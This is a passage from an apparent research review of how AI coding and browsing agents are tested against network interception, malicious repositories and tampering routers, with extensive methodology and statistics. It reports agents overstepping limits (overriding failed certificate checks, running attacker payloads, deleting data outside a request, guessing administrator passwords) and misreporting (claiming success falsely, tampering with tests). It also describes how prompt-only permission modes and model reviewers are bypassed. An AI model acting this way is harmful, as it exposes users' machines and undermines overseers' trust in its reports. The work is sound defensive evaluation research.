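GPT-5.4 suggested checking for rewriting and comparing the homepage with a feed. The first suggestion is better. Zhao and Cui describe such feeds as authenticated in an earlier draft, but the feed would travel over the same network as the homepage. An attacker who can forge one can forge the other, so a match would not prove that the homepage was real. A mismatch could still reveal tampering, since a careless attacker might alter only the homepage.

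ClawTrap's web page *Fabricated News Injection* shows a response from GPT-5-mini beside one from GPT-5.4, and labels the first model's behaviour "Higher Risk" and the second's "Defensive Behavior". The labels are fair for the responses shown, but rating the models themselves would require many more runs.

The second demonstration left Google's homepage in place and added a fake, urgent warning. The user asked the agent to visit the site and describe it. GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5, identified the warning as injected or illegitimate. They suggested causes including a browser extension, an intercepting proxy and tampering on the local network. GPT-5-nano mostly listed the page's title, language setting, scripts and structural elements, and did not treat the warning as a security problem.

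GPT-5-nano's failure was milder than GPT-5-mini's because it did not obey the warning or present it to the user as genuine, but it also did not tell the user about the tampering. Zhao and Cui warn in *A MITM-Based Red-Teaming Framework for Real-world OpenClaw Security Evaluation* that a believable pop-up could lead an agent to retrieve secrets or open local files. Neither demonstration shows an agent doing so.

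Zhao and Cui conclude that stronger models are better at working out where a page came from. All the published responses fit that conclusion, but GPT-5-mini is both smaller and older than GPT-5.4, so either difference could explain the result. The paper says the small model shown the fake warning was GPT-5-nano, while the earlier draft's account of the same demonstration names GPT-5.4-nano. If the draft is right, the comparison with GPT-5.4 was within one generation and would be better evidence that size matters.

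Zhao and Cui call the work preliminary and leave success rates and how often agents finish their tasks under attack for later versions. The earlier draft describes an evaluator that judges each run, but neither version gives its scores. Live websites would complicate such measurements because a page may change between runs, and the tester would then be comparing responses to different material.

ClawTrap's two tasks involve browsing, and neither requires the agent to write code, install software or log in to a server. This limits what a developer can conclude from GPT-5.4's caution. When a user asks what is on a page, the agent can point out that the page looks forged and still answer the question. In Nußer's repository test, acting on the same suspicion would have meant interrupting the task and going without the code, and Codex continued.

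ClawTrap's test almost certainly did not include certificate failures. Zhao and Cui do not mention certificates, although in their draft encrypted web traffic passes through the interceptor, which uses a component of mitmproxy, a common traffic-inspection tool. According to mitmproxy's *About Certificates*, the tool can decrypt traffic only if the client trusts its certificate authority. Otherwise, a browser shows a warning that the user has to click through for every site. The pages in both demonstrations seem to have loaded normally, so the agents' machines probably already trusted the interceptor, as in Pye's captures.

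### A clean repository with a remote payload

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) presents a demonstration by 0DIN in which the attacker controls only a public repository and a record on the internet. A developer asks Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. Claude Code reads the setup notes, installs the required packages and tries to use the program, which stops with an ordinary error. The error message includes a command to initialise the program. Claude Code runs it, which starts a setup script that fetches a value from the attacker's record and executes it. This value is the payload, and it gives the attacker a shell with the developer's own permissions. Certificate checks don't prevent the attack. Scanning the repository doesn't find the payload, because it is stored in the attacker's record, where the attacker can replace it at any time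 without changing the code.

Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that every file in the repository passes review is somewhat generous, since the setup script runs whatever it has just downloaded, and a careful reviewer could object to that without seeing the payload. They classify the attack as indirect prompt injection, as does SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories*, but a developer who followed the setup notes by hand would have run the same payload. Claude Code treated the initialisation error as routine, much as Codex treated a failed certificate check as an obstacle to the task. Hall and Engelbrecht do not give the number of attempts, the model version or the permission mode.

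### What a single demonstration can prove

A single run of a demonstration can prove that a failure is possible, however rare it is. In Nußer's tests, Codex recognised interception and continued anyway, so an agent's ability to recognise interception does not guarantee that it will refuse to continue. This gives designers of coding agents a reason to enforce the check outside the model. OpenAI reproduced the problem after Nußer reported it, which makes it unlikely that a quirk of Nußer's equipment was responsible.

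How often the failure happens is a separate matter. Suppose that an agent overrides a failed check with probability *p*, independently each time. A tester who makes *n* attempts will see at least one override with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the attack's success rate *p* is 5%, a single attempt will usually fail, but 20 attempts will produce at least one success 64% of the time. If *p* is 90%, the first attempt will probably succeed. Testers could publish identical videos in both cases. Reporting the number of attempts would help a great deal, though even a success on the only attempt leaves a wide range of possible rates, since it would happen one time in ten if *p* were only 10%.

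The same formula shows why a low override rate can still be dangerous. An attacker who stays on the network gets another chance whenever the agent opens a new connection. An agent that overrides 5% of failed checks has a 64% chance of overriding at least one if it meets 20 during a long task. This figure assumes that the checks are independent, which is unlikely in practice, since an agent that has disabled a check once may keep it disabled for the rest of the task.

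A demonstration in which the agent behaves well is even harder to generalise from. GPT-5.4 looks careful in both ClawTrap cases. A few weeks later, *BrokenClaw Part 5* (veganmosfet, 2026) tested prompt injection against OpenClaw running the same model. The agent fetched a web page in one scenario and summarised an email in another, and GPT-5.4 eventually ran untrusted code in both. The attacks were different, so these results do not contradict ClawTrap's, but either set alone would give a poor idea of how the model behaves.

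Agents sometimes skip certificate checks even without an attacker, so a video of an attacked run can't show whether the agent would have skipped the check anyway. Readers also can't rank the products from these demonstrations. Codex ran attacker-supplied code from an intercepted connection, while Claude Code ran it from a repository the attacker owned. Neither post gives the model version, and neither tester tried their attack on the other agent.

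## Controlled experiments with recorded sessions

Two runs of the same coding agent on the same task rarely go the same way. The model may open a different file first or try a different fix, which changes everything that follows. If a tester attacks only one run, some of the differences between the two will have nothing to do with the attack. In July 2026, Fu and colleagues avoided most of this problem by recording a session once and replaying it with one response altered. They used the method to test how Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode respond when a router tampers with the model's output.

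### Why live runs are hard to compare

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents vary from run to run. They ran 12 combinations of model, agent program and settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores over its ten attempts at the benchmark ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and these small early differences led to different solutions.

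Half of these runs used a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each word. At zero the model should always choose the most likely word, yet the scores varied about as much as before. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) attributes such variation to the way providers run their models. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly changes the rounding in the calculations. Shah found that a local model with a fixed random seed, handling one request at a time, repeated itself exactly, but most developers use hosted models.

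A score over 500 tasks also averages out much of the variation that a tester sees on one task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested three agents on two models, giving each of the six pairings the same machine-learning task 52 times. A typical pairing's scores varied more between identical runs than the average scores varied between pairings. They estimate that a tester would need roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent to detect the differences they saw.

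Waiting makes the comparison worse because providers change their hosted models. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent sessions, is therefore designed to treat the same prompt sent a month later as a new experiment.

Live runs also make attacks hard to compare, because the response a tester wants to alter may come at a different point in each run or never come. For example, the model might propose running the project's tests on the fifth turn in one run, on the ninth in another, and never in a third.

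### How SIDEL replays a session

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again and may get different answers, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter fixes what the agent receives. Fu and colleagues' system, SIDEL, combines the two by fixing the model's responses but letting the agent's tools run live.

SIDEL is a router with three modes. In recording mode, it forwards the agent's requests to the provider, returns the responses unchanged and saves both. In replay mode, which serves as the baseline, it answers each request with the recorded response from the matching turn. In the third mode, it replays the same recording but alters one response before delivering it.

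The real agent program works in an isolated container with a fresh copy of the project, where it actually edits the files and runs the commands.

In slightly simplified notation, let *p*<sub>*t*</sub> be the provider's recorded response on turn *t*, and *d*<sub>*t*</sub> the response that the router delivers. If the tester alters turn *k*, then

*d*<sub>*t*</sub> = *p*<sub>*t*</sub> for every *t* ≠ *k*, and *d*<sub>*k*</sub> = *ρ*(*q*<sub>*k*</sub>, *h*<sub>*k*</sub>, *p*<sub>*k*</sub>).

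Here *ρ* is the alteration, which can depend on the agent's request *q* and the conversation so far, *h*. Both replays start from identical copies of the project and deliver the same responses before turn *k*. The copies are therefore still identical when the altered response arrives, unless a tool behaves differently the second time. The tester can then attribute the first difference between the copies to the alteration.

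A replay can only test the parts of an agent that run live. Chawla and Koul (2026) showed this in *Chronicle* with six recorded failures of small simulated agents, such as a refund of the wrong size. They first replayed every part of each session, including the faulty tool's output. The test still reported a failure after they repaired the tool, because the repaired version never ran. When they replayed only the model's first response and ran the rest live, the test failed the faulty tool and passed the repaired one in all six cases. In SIDEL, only the agent program and its tools run live, so a replay can show whether the program stops an altered call but not how the model would respond to the result.

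### One altered turn

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a calendar program that gets leap years wrong. On the fifth turn of the recorded session, the model proposes running the program's tests. The tester alters this turn by adding a second tool call that creates an empty file.

| | Provider sent | Router delivered | Agent executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline replay | A sentence announcing the tests, and a call to run them | The same | The tests |
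| Altered replay | The same | The same sentence and call, plus a call to create an empty file | The tests, then the call that creates the file |

The provider's log would contain a harmless response in both cases. The agent's transcript of the altered replay would contain two tool calls, with no sign that the model had proposed only one of them. SIDEL therefore keeps both the provider's response and the delivered one. It records execution separately because, if the agent had asked for approval and the developer had refused, the router would have delivered the same response but the file would not exist.

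Fu and colleagues use the term "control gap" for the difference between what the provider produced and what the agent executed. They created this gap in four increasingly subtle ways. The router replaced the whole response with a malicious call, added a malicious call to the genuine response, added a malicious call and had a model rewrite the text to match, or had a model generate a new response that blended the genuine and malicious versions.

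The sixth turn shows a weakness in the method. The recorded response for that turn was the model's reply to the test results alone, so it cannot react to the output of the extra call. A live model would have received that output too, and might have asked why the file existed or warned the developer. The mismatch is larger if the router replaces the whole response, because the tests then never run and the next recorded response may discuss results that the agent never obtained.

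A replay system therefore needs a rule for requests that don't fit the recording. Chawla and Koul's system stops with an error if the agent calls a replayed component more or fewer times than in the original session. Fu and colleagues refer to matched turns but don't explain what SIDEL does when a turn has no match. In one comparison, their altered sessions averaged 0.30 to 2.13 more turns than the baseline. Replaying a fixed list of responses would not normally add two turns, so some sessions may have gone beyond the recording.

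The alternative is to change one step and let the model continue live, as Shah does to find which step caused a failure. The model can then react to the change, but its reactions vary, so Shah repeats each continuation many times and compares the distributions of outcomes. This design would be better for testing whether a model notices an attack afterwards. The fixed recording needs fewer runs and is easier to interpret when testing whether anything stops the altered call before it executes.

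### The samples and tasks

Fu and colleagues wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 in each of four categories: running malicious code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and carrying out a supply-chain attack, for example by adding a malicious package to the project. The calls run a shell command in 277 samples, create a file in 74 and edit one in 49. Each sample includes a sentence that presents the action as routine work.

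The tasks were three randomly selected issues from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark similar to SWE-bench Verified. Each of the 400 malicious calls was inserted once into each task, at a randomly chosen turn, which gave 1,200 runs per condition. In most experiments, a session could last up to 25 turns.

One task involved a bug in SQLFluff, a tool that checks the style of database queries. The agent made a plan, read the code for the relevant rule and looked through its tests. On the fourth turn, the router delivered a command that downloads a script without checking the server's certificate and runs it. The agent ran the command without review. The model had made no mistake, unlike in Nußer's weather attack on Codex, which ended in much the same way after the model accepted a false page.

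The samples are intended for measurement, and Fu and colleagues say they are not meant to reflect what real attackers do. The even split between categories was a design choice, so the results do not show which attacks are most common.

### No denials in any tested mode

The study's main measure is the defence success rate, the share of malicious tool calls denied before execution:

defence success rate = malicious calls denied ÷ malicious calls delivered.

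The denial rate was 0% for all four agents at all four levels of alteration in high-autonomy mode, across 19,200 runs (1,200 in each of the 16 conditions).

This part of the result was nearly certain in advance. The tester had set each agent to execute actions without asking, so little could deny a call. Nobody was reading the text, so the subtlety of the alteration could hardly matter. The stricter modes are more informative because they include restrictions or reviews that might have stopped the call. Fu and colleagues tested ten modes in all, and the defence success rate was 0% in every one.

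| Agent | High-autonomy mode | Other modes tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | bypassPermissions | plan, acceptEdits, auto |
| Codex | Full Access | Auto |
| Cursor | Run Everything | Auto-review |
| OpenCode | Build, with every action allowed | Plan |

The model's training could not help in any of these modes, because the altered call can reach the model only on a later turn, after the agent has acted. To check whether the choice of model mattered, Fu and colleagues ran Claude Code in high-autonomy mode with four models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The defence success rate was 0% with each.

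In plan mode, Claude Code is supposed to read files and propose changes without making any. Fu and colleagues report that it enforces this restriction through the prompt, by instructing the model. A router does not have to follow those instructions, so when it inserts a call that writes a file, the agent program executes the call. Enforcing the restriction in the agent program would avoid this weakness.

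Some of the other modes have a model review actions before they run. The agent sends its review requests through the same router, which can tamper with the verdicts as easily as with the tool calls. It is unclear how much the router actually did so. Each run contained only one injection, and Fu and colleagues do not say whether the router forged approvals or the reviewing models approved the malicious calls themselves. The distinction matters to anyone designing a reviewer, because a direct connection to the provider would solve the first problem and not the second. (When they gave Claude Code a separate reviewer with a direct connection, it did deny some of the calls.)

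The result for acceptEdits is harder to understand. Judging by its name, this mode approves file edits automatically, but most of the samples were shell commands. Fu and colleagues do not explain what approved the commands.

The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode, which asks the user for approval, because a person's decisions would have affected the results. This was sensible for an automated experiment, but it excluded the mode in which a user might have refused a command. A developer who reads every command would presumably catch some of the 400, such as an unexplained download in the middle of a bug fix. Measuring how many a developer would miss after dozens of approval requests in a day would require a different experiment.

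In terms of the four outcome stages, a defence success rate of 0% means that every call was accepted, but it does not measure how many attacks achieved their goal.

Fu and colleagues used three tasks and ran each pair of task and malicious call once per condition, so the 1,200 runs are far from 1,200 independent pieces of evidence. This matters less for the 0% result than it might appear to, because an agent program that never asks for approval will behave the same way on the next task, and a thousand more runs would probably add nothing. Other releases and stricter permission settings could give different results. The paper names the four agents without their release numbers, which makes it difficult to tell whether a later version has changed.

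Testing only three tasks is a more serious limit for the study's other finding, about whether the developer would notice an attack. Claude Code still completed the original tasks almost as often after an attack. Its success rate fell by 0.91 percentage points with each of the two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with the other two. These comparisons covered only the simplest alteration, in which the router replaces the whole response. Sessions on other projects could easily be more or less fragile.

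### Arrival and execution

An agent can execute an altered call only if it accepts the call as valid. The format differs between agents, and a clumsy alteration could produce an error. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether agents accept altered calls, using a research proxy named Mine.

The researchers sent 1,000 requests per attack type through each of four agents (OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code). *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), which quotes the study, gives the results for the two attack types that inject content. The altered call arrived in a valid form in 100% of cases when the proxy replaced a command, and in 99.6% when it replaced the name of a software package with that of an attacker's package. None of the four agents checked whether the response was still the one the provider had sent.

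Liu and colleagues describe these percentages as measurements of compatibility rather than attack success, since an approval prompt or a sandbox may still block a well-formed call. An agent that asked a careful user to approve every command could score 100% without executing any of the altered calls. The test does show that differences between the agents' formats don't protect them. It also covers OpenClaw, which SIDEL's experiments did not.

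### Fixes that pass their tests

Shell commands that download scripts are at least visible in the agent's transcript. Luo and colleagues studied an attack that is harder to notice, in which the router changes a few words of the code the model wrote. The code still works but now contains a security flaw.

In their main experiment, Luo and colleagues used bugs from SWE-bench Verified in Django, a framework for building websites. Each bug comes with public tests that check whether the fix works. For each one, they added a security test hidden from both the agent and the developer. Of the 18 bugs they considered, 12 were suitable for the attack, and testing each with five models gave 60 cases.

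In one case, the task was to correct how Django joins a list of texts for display on a web page. The researchers also ran this case with the ordinary version of Claude Code. The model's fix kept a safeguard that stops a visitor's text from being treated as part of the page's code. The router removed the safeguard by changing one function in one line. Claude Code applied the edit, all the unit tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. The same thing happened with all five models.

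Across the Django cases, the hidden security test failed in 69.0% of attacked runs, against 10.5% of honest ones. The public tests passed in 51.7% of attacked runs, compared with about 60% without the attack. Luo and colleagues run these results together in their introduction, where the hidden test fails in 69.0% of cases with the public tests still passing. That cannot be right, because only 51.7% of the runs passed the public tests at all. If *x* is the share of runs that did both, the two separate rates give only

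69.0% + 51.7% − 100% ≤ *x* ≤ 51.7%,

so *x* lies somewhere between 20.7% and 51.7%. Even the lower figure would mean that one attacked fix in five looked correct and was insecure.

The results on APPS, a collection of programming exercises, do not have this problem. Luo and colleagues used 100 exercises with each model. Among attacked solutions that passed the public tests, 99.7% contained the weakness the router introduced, while no solution produced without the attack did. The attack weakened the code in 72.6% of all exercises, including those where the solution failed its tests. Since 62.4% of attacked solutions passed, about 62% of all exercises must have ended with insecure code that passed its tests. However, the exercises are much simpler than repairs to Django, and the router had more freedom in where to put the flaw.

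All these rates come from single runs. Luo and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 57.6% to 77.4% for the Django figure. The interval is wide, but all of it is far from the honest rate. They also acknowledge that their hidden tests are only a proxy for security in real use.

The insecure line appears in the diff, the list of changes that a developer reviews before accepting a fix, and someone who knows Django well could recognise it. The claim that nothing a developer normally inspects would reveal the attack is therefore too strong. The experiments do establish that public tests provide almost no protection, because the tests check whether the program works, and the router leaves it working.

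### The comparison with prompt injection

Luo and colleagues also tested non-coding agents on the Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten professional roles. Altering the response redirected the agent in 89.1% of cases, while direct prompt injection, which puts the attacker's instructions in the prompt, succeeded in 42.6%.

Luo and colleagues say that the comparison between routers and prompt injection is not like-for-like, so it does not show that routers are twice as dangerous. A gap was to be expected, because only prompt injection depends on the model following the attacker's instructions.

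The differences between models are more surprising. The router's success rate on ASB ranged from 61.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4% with MiniMax-M2.5. If the attack bypassed the model completely, the choice of model should not matter this much. Luo and colleagues do not explain the gap. The model may have received the results of the altered action in a later turn and declined to continue, so that an attack needing several steps failed partway. SIDEL's recordings would not show this kind of resistance. Altering one recorded turn and letting each model continue live, as Shah does, could test this explanation.

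### How many agents the results apply to

According to the abstract of Luo and colleagues' paper, roughly 88% of mainstream agents use a configuration in which traffic passes through a relay. Their own count is 23 of 25 applications, which is 92%. (A count of 22 would give 88%, so the abstract may preserve an earlier figure.)

The discrepancy is small, but the word "use" is a bigger problem, because the 23 applications allow such a configuration but many of their users may connect directly to the provider. The sample also favours a high figure, because Luo and colleagues drew it from the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, and applications that are popular on a router can be expected to support routers. Although the count is good evidence that the option is widespread, it doesn't reliably show how many developers have a third party between their agent and its model.

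Fu and colleagues, Luo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each ran the tampering router themselves, so their percentages apply only when a router alters a response. A developer's actual risk also depends on how likely that is. If *h* is the chance that a router alters a tool call during a session, and *s* is the chance that the agent then executes it, the risk of executing an altered call is *h* × *s*. In these experiments, *s* was close to 1 for an agent in high-autonomy mode, so the risk for such an agent is roughly *h*.

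## Controls, repetition and scoring

In the replay experiments, every altered session had an unaltered version as a baseline. Most staged demonstrations have no baseline, so they don't show whether the agent would have dropped the same check without an attack. To find out, a tester has to run the same task with no attack, repeat it often enough to estimate a rate, and score each run by what changed on the machine.

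### What agents do when nobody attacks

In *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt*, Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman (2025) made an early measurement of how often coding agents act insecurely during routine work. They ran OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, on 93 set-up tasks, such as installing a project's dependencies or configuring a database. They used five models from 2024 and 2025, added no security instructions, and collected 12,462 actions in 455 runs. A language model labelled each action as secure or insecure. It flagged 228 actions as insecure, across 94 runs (20.7%). The share of runs with at least one flagged action ranged from 16.1% with GPT-4o to 26.9% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

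All five models are now old, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest. Most of the flagged actions exposed a secret, for example by writing a password into a script, and had little to do with networks. Two smaller categories, running downloaded code without verifying it and switching off a protection such as SSH's host-key check, are more relevant to interception. They account for 5 and 4, respectively, of Claude 4 Sonnet's 73 flagged actions, so at most 9 of its 93 runs contained either.

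The paper's examples are milder than the category names suggest. The unverified downloads are well-known installation scripts that the agent ran without inspecting, apparently with the certificate check still on. In the one host-key example, the machine was connecting to itself, so an attacker on the network could not have intercepted the connection. The study shows that agents take shortcuts unprovoked, but it gives no baseline for how often they override a failed check.

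Runs with an insecure step also completed their tasks less often. With GPT-4.1, 31.2% of these runs succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Agents may take shortcuts when they are stuck, or runs that go badly may last longer and give agents more chances to take one.

### How much the detector missed

Kozak and colleagues labelled 500 actions by hand and found 18 insecure ones. Their detector caught 11 of the 18, a recall of 61.1%, and raised no false alarms. If it did equally well on the full set, the true number of insecure actions would be about

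228 ÷ 0.611 ≈ 373,

or 3.0% of all actions instead of the reported 1.8%. The hand-labelled sample points the same way, since 18 in 500 is 3.6%.

This correction is rough because it depends on only 18 insecure actions. A 95% confidence interval for the recall runs from about 39% to 80%, which puts the corrected total between 290 and 590. The researchers also tuned the detector on the same 500 actions they used to measure it, so it probably misses a larger share of insecure actions in new data. However, most of the actions it missed were ambiguous and might be acceptable on a test machine, so a more lenient reviewer would have found a higher recall. Eleven correct flags are also too few to rule out false alarms, because a detector that is wrong in one flag out of five would still get eleven in a row right about 9% of the time.

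The true share of runs with an insecure step is probably between 21% and 34%. The upper figure comes from dividing the 20.7% of runs that were flagged by the detector's recall of 61%. It is too high because a run counts once however many insecure steps it contains, and the flagged runs averaged 2.4. If a run has two and the detector catches each with a probability of 61%, it misses both only 15% of the time.

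### Evidence on newer agents

More recent studies have measured a related tendency of agents to do more than the user asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and checked whether they also did things outside the request, such as deleting the only backup of some passwords. Across about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI did so at rates of 5.4% to 27.7%, and OpenHands, which asks before continuing, at rates of 0.2% to 4.5%.

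Each request had two versions, which differed only in whether they included a block of text stating what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code overstepped in 0% of scenarios with this block and 17.1% without it. The reported p-value is 0.00024, or 2 × (1/2)<sup>13</sup>, which implies that 13 scenarios changed outcome, all in the same direction. This would rarely happen by chance. In an interception test, one passage about certificates in the prompt could hide the behaviour under study, so the attacked runs and the control runs need exactly the same wording.

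*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found out-of-scope actions in 19.51% of 10,000 harmless runs. Its sampling method favoured the scenarios that triggered these actions most, so the figure does not estimate how often users encounter them. OpenHands had the lowest rates in *Overeager Coding Agents*, but in *SNARE* its pairing with the model GLM-5 had the highest rate, 57.2%. The two studies used different scenarios and scoring rules, either of which could explain the reversal. Testers therefore need a baseline from the same set-up as the attack, because a published rate from another benchmark could be very different.

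Neither study measured skipped certificate checks. Jha and colleagues' counts of weakened transport security are a closer measure, although their proxy may have caused some of the failures. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) covers nine pairings of agent and model and reports that agents install software from untrusted sources "almost unconditionally", but those agents were being attacked through altered set-up instructions.

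### Three conditions for one task

A sound interception test runs the same task under three conditions.

| Condition | What the agent's connection reaches | What a careful agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal network | The real server, with a valid certificate | Completes the task with the checks on |
| Innocent certificate failure | Genuine content, behind an expired or untrusted certificate | Reports the problem, or repairs its cause without dropping the check |
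| Hostile interception | Altered content, behind an untrusted certificate | The same as for an innocent failure |

Let *r*<sub>N</sub>, *r*<sub>I</sub> and *r*<sub>H</sub> be the shares of normal, innocent-failure and hostile runs in which the agent drops a certificate check. The normal rate *r*<sub>N</sub> measures how often the agent does this out of habit. The difference *r*<sub>I</sub> − *r*<sub>N</sub> measures the effect of seeing an error, and *r*<sub>H</sub> − *r*<sub>I</sub> measures the additional effect of the attacker.

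Suppose the agent drops the check in 2 of 100 normal runs, 60 of 100 runs with an innocent failure and 63 of 100 hostile runs. The error alone accounts for 58 of the 61 extra cases in the hostile runs, even though a video of one would look like a successful deception. The agent is still unsafe, because an attacker can cause the error at will, but the remedy is to change how the agent handles errors. Better detection of attacks would do little. If the hostile figure were 90, something the attacker supplied would be raising the rate further, perhaps a page containing a command that turns the check off. Nußer's weather test did not rule out that possibility.

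If both conditions use the same kind of certificate, the innocent and hostile rates should differ only slightly, because the agent cannot tell the conditions apart until it has dropped the certificate check and received the content. The tester therefore also needs to record whether the agent runs what it downloaded. If it runs altered downloads as often as genuine ones, it isn't inspecting them effectively.

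Some of the innocent failures should have a legitimate repair. For example, a company's authority certificate might be available on the machine but not yet installed in the agent's container. Without such cases, an agent that gives up at the first error would get a perfect score. Chen and colleagues used such a mix in their benchmark, ImpasseBench. They ran 102 repair tasks both without faults and with up to twelve innocent faults, some of which cleared on a retry while others needed outside help.

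None of the twelve is a certificate failure, but the results show that an innocent fault can lead an agent to act unsafely. When only outside help could fix the fault, Gemini 3.5 Flash made an unsafe request in 18.0% of runs. Across the models, these requests included guessing administrator passwords and tampering with tests. Every unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected in these runs came after the agent had seen enough evidence to know it was blocked.

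Testers can also cause certificate failures by mistake. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), the researchers forgot to install their inspection certificate in some containers, and their attack-research agent got around the errors by switching to unencrypted downloads. A scorer looking only for disabled certificate checks would miss this, because an unencrypted connection has no certificate to check.

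The tester's machine should stay on the network path in all three conditions, so that any delay it adds affects every run equally. On the normal network, it forwards encrypted traffic untouched. Mixing the order of the runs also helps, because a provider might update the model halfway through and make one condition look worse than another.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent respects the failed check in all 20 hostile runs. If its true override rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>. Setting that equal to 5% gives

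*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/20</sup> ≈ 0.139.

At 95% confidence, 20 clean runs rule out only override rates above 14%, because an agent that overrides the check 14% of the time would still pass all 20 runs about 5% of the time. The upper limit after *n* clean runs is roughly 3/*n*. Ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 clean runs, and above 1% takes 299.

Comparing conditions takes more runs. If the true rates are 10% and 20%, a tester needs about 200 runs under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

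### Why 1,200 runs can be worth far fewer

These calculations assume that runs are independent, but runs on the same task tend to end the same way. *Your Harness is Not Secure* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether command-line agents would carry out malicious requests on a simulated company network. On the 74 tasks that spelled out an attack technique, Gemini CLI succeeded in 29 with one attempt at each and 33 with five. If every attempt had the same 39% chance of success, five attempts per task should have brought the total to about 68. Gemini CLI could do some of the tasks and almost never managed the others, so repeating the same tasks added little information.

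The SIDEL experiments by Fu and colleagues have the same structure, with 1,200 runs per condition but only three tasks. The 400 runs on each task share one project, one set of tests and one recorded session. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the formula

*n*<sub>effective</sub> = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same task. With *n* = 1,200, *m* = 400 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the runs carry as much information as 29 independent ones. Even at *ρ* = 0.01 they are worth only 240. The formula also ignores the reuse of each malicious call in all three tasks, which could reduce the figure further.

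The agents in those runs never denied a call, and *ρ* cannot be estimated from results that don't vary. If the runs were independent, 1,200 without a denial would rule out denial rates above 0.25%. If the task fully determined the outcome, the runs would amount to only three observations, which would rule out only rates above 63%. The conclusion is safer than that for high-autonomy modes, because it follows from how the agent programs work.

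Chen and colleagues account for shared tasks when they calculate their confidence intervals. They draw 102 tasks at random from the original 102, allowing repeats, and keep all the runs for each task drawn. They recalculate the result, repeat the process many times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With three tasks, only ten different selections are possible, so the method would be almost useless.

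A tester with a limited budget should usually add tasks before adding repeats. At *ρ* = 0.1, 300 runs spread over 100 tasks give about as much information as 250 independent runs, while 300 runs spread over five tasks give about as much as 43. A few repeats per task still help show how much the agent varies when nothing else changes.

### Checking the machine

An agent's closing message doesn't reliably show whether an attack took effect. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave harmful instructions to OpenClaw running on six models and compared its replies with the state of the operating system. The two didn't match in 8.0% to 10.0% of cases, depending on the model. In 4.6% to 6.0% of cases, the agent reported success but nothing had changed, and in 2.9% to 4.8% it refused in words although the operation had already gone through.

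Zhang and colleagues give good evidence that agents can refuse an operation they have already completed, but their estimate of how often this happens is less reliable. The scoring rules put an agent that agrees to the request without confirming that it has finished in the same category as one that refuses, so some of these cases may not be refusals. Human reviewers disagreed with the automated judge of the agent's words in 3.99% of the 351 cases they checked, which is about as large as the estimate itself. The judge of the system state had a lower error rate, 1.99%.

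The command-line benchmark in *Your Harness is Not Secure*, AdvCLI, ignores the agent's account and uses three kinds of check, all fixed in advance:

- A probe runs in a separate session and looks for the effect, such as a missing file.
- A trigger brings about the event that a delayed effect is waiting for.
- A verify check runs in the agent's own session after it finishes, to find temporary files and settings that exist only there.

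All three would be useful in an interception test. A probe can look for the empty file that a harmless payload creates. In Nußer's repository test, the backdoor could end up inside the project without running, so the tester would have to trigger it by building the project and then probe for its effect. A verify check could reveal that the agent had turned off certificate checks for the rest of its session, which a separate session would not show. The tester should also probe before each run, because a reset can fail. The clean-up commands failed in 2.85% of the cases that the LITMUS reviewers examined.

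AdvCLI also reports attempts and effects separately, much like the outcome stages described earlier. On average, agents started to act on 52.0% of the malicious requests and achieved the requested effect on 29.8%. The 52.0% figure counts any tool use, so an agent that listed a folder and then declined would count as having started.

### Errors by automated judges

Some outcomes, such as whether an agent suspected interception, leave no trace on the machine and have to be judged from the agent's transcript. Researchers often use a language model as the judge. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested how an incomplete record affects these judgments by showing each run to seven models, first in full and then with some of the detail hidden.

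| What the researchers hid | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| The individual operations inside a larger action | 31.0% |
| Work that the agent had delegated to another agent | 30.9% |
| Earlier parts of the history | 20.3% |

A verdict counted as lost if it became wrong or the judge no longer gave a usable one. Restoring the missing detail recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. Some losses may have been ordinary inconsistency, since a judge can reach a different verdict on a second reading.

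Coding agents can produce incomplete records. Codex, for instance, compresses long conversations, which could remove the step in which it turned off a certificate check. A judge should therefore get the full log. Requiring the judge to cite evidence before giving a verdict also helps. When detail was missing, judges that answered directly tended to give wrong verdicts, while those that had to cite evidence more often gave no verdict. A person can then review the case, whereas a wrong verdict may go unnoticed.

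### Equal rates, different guarantees

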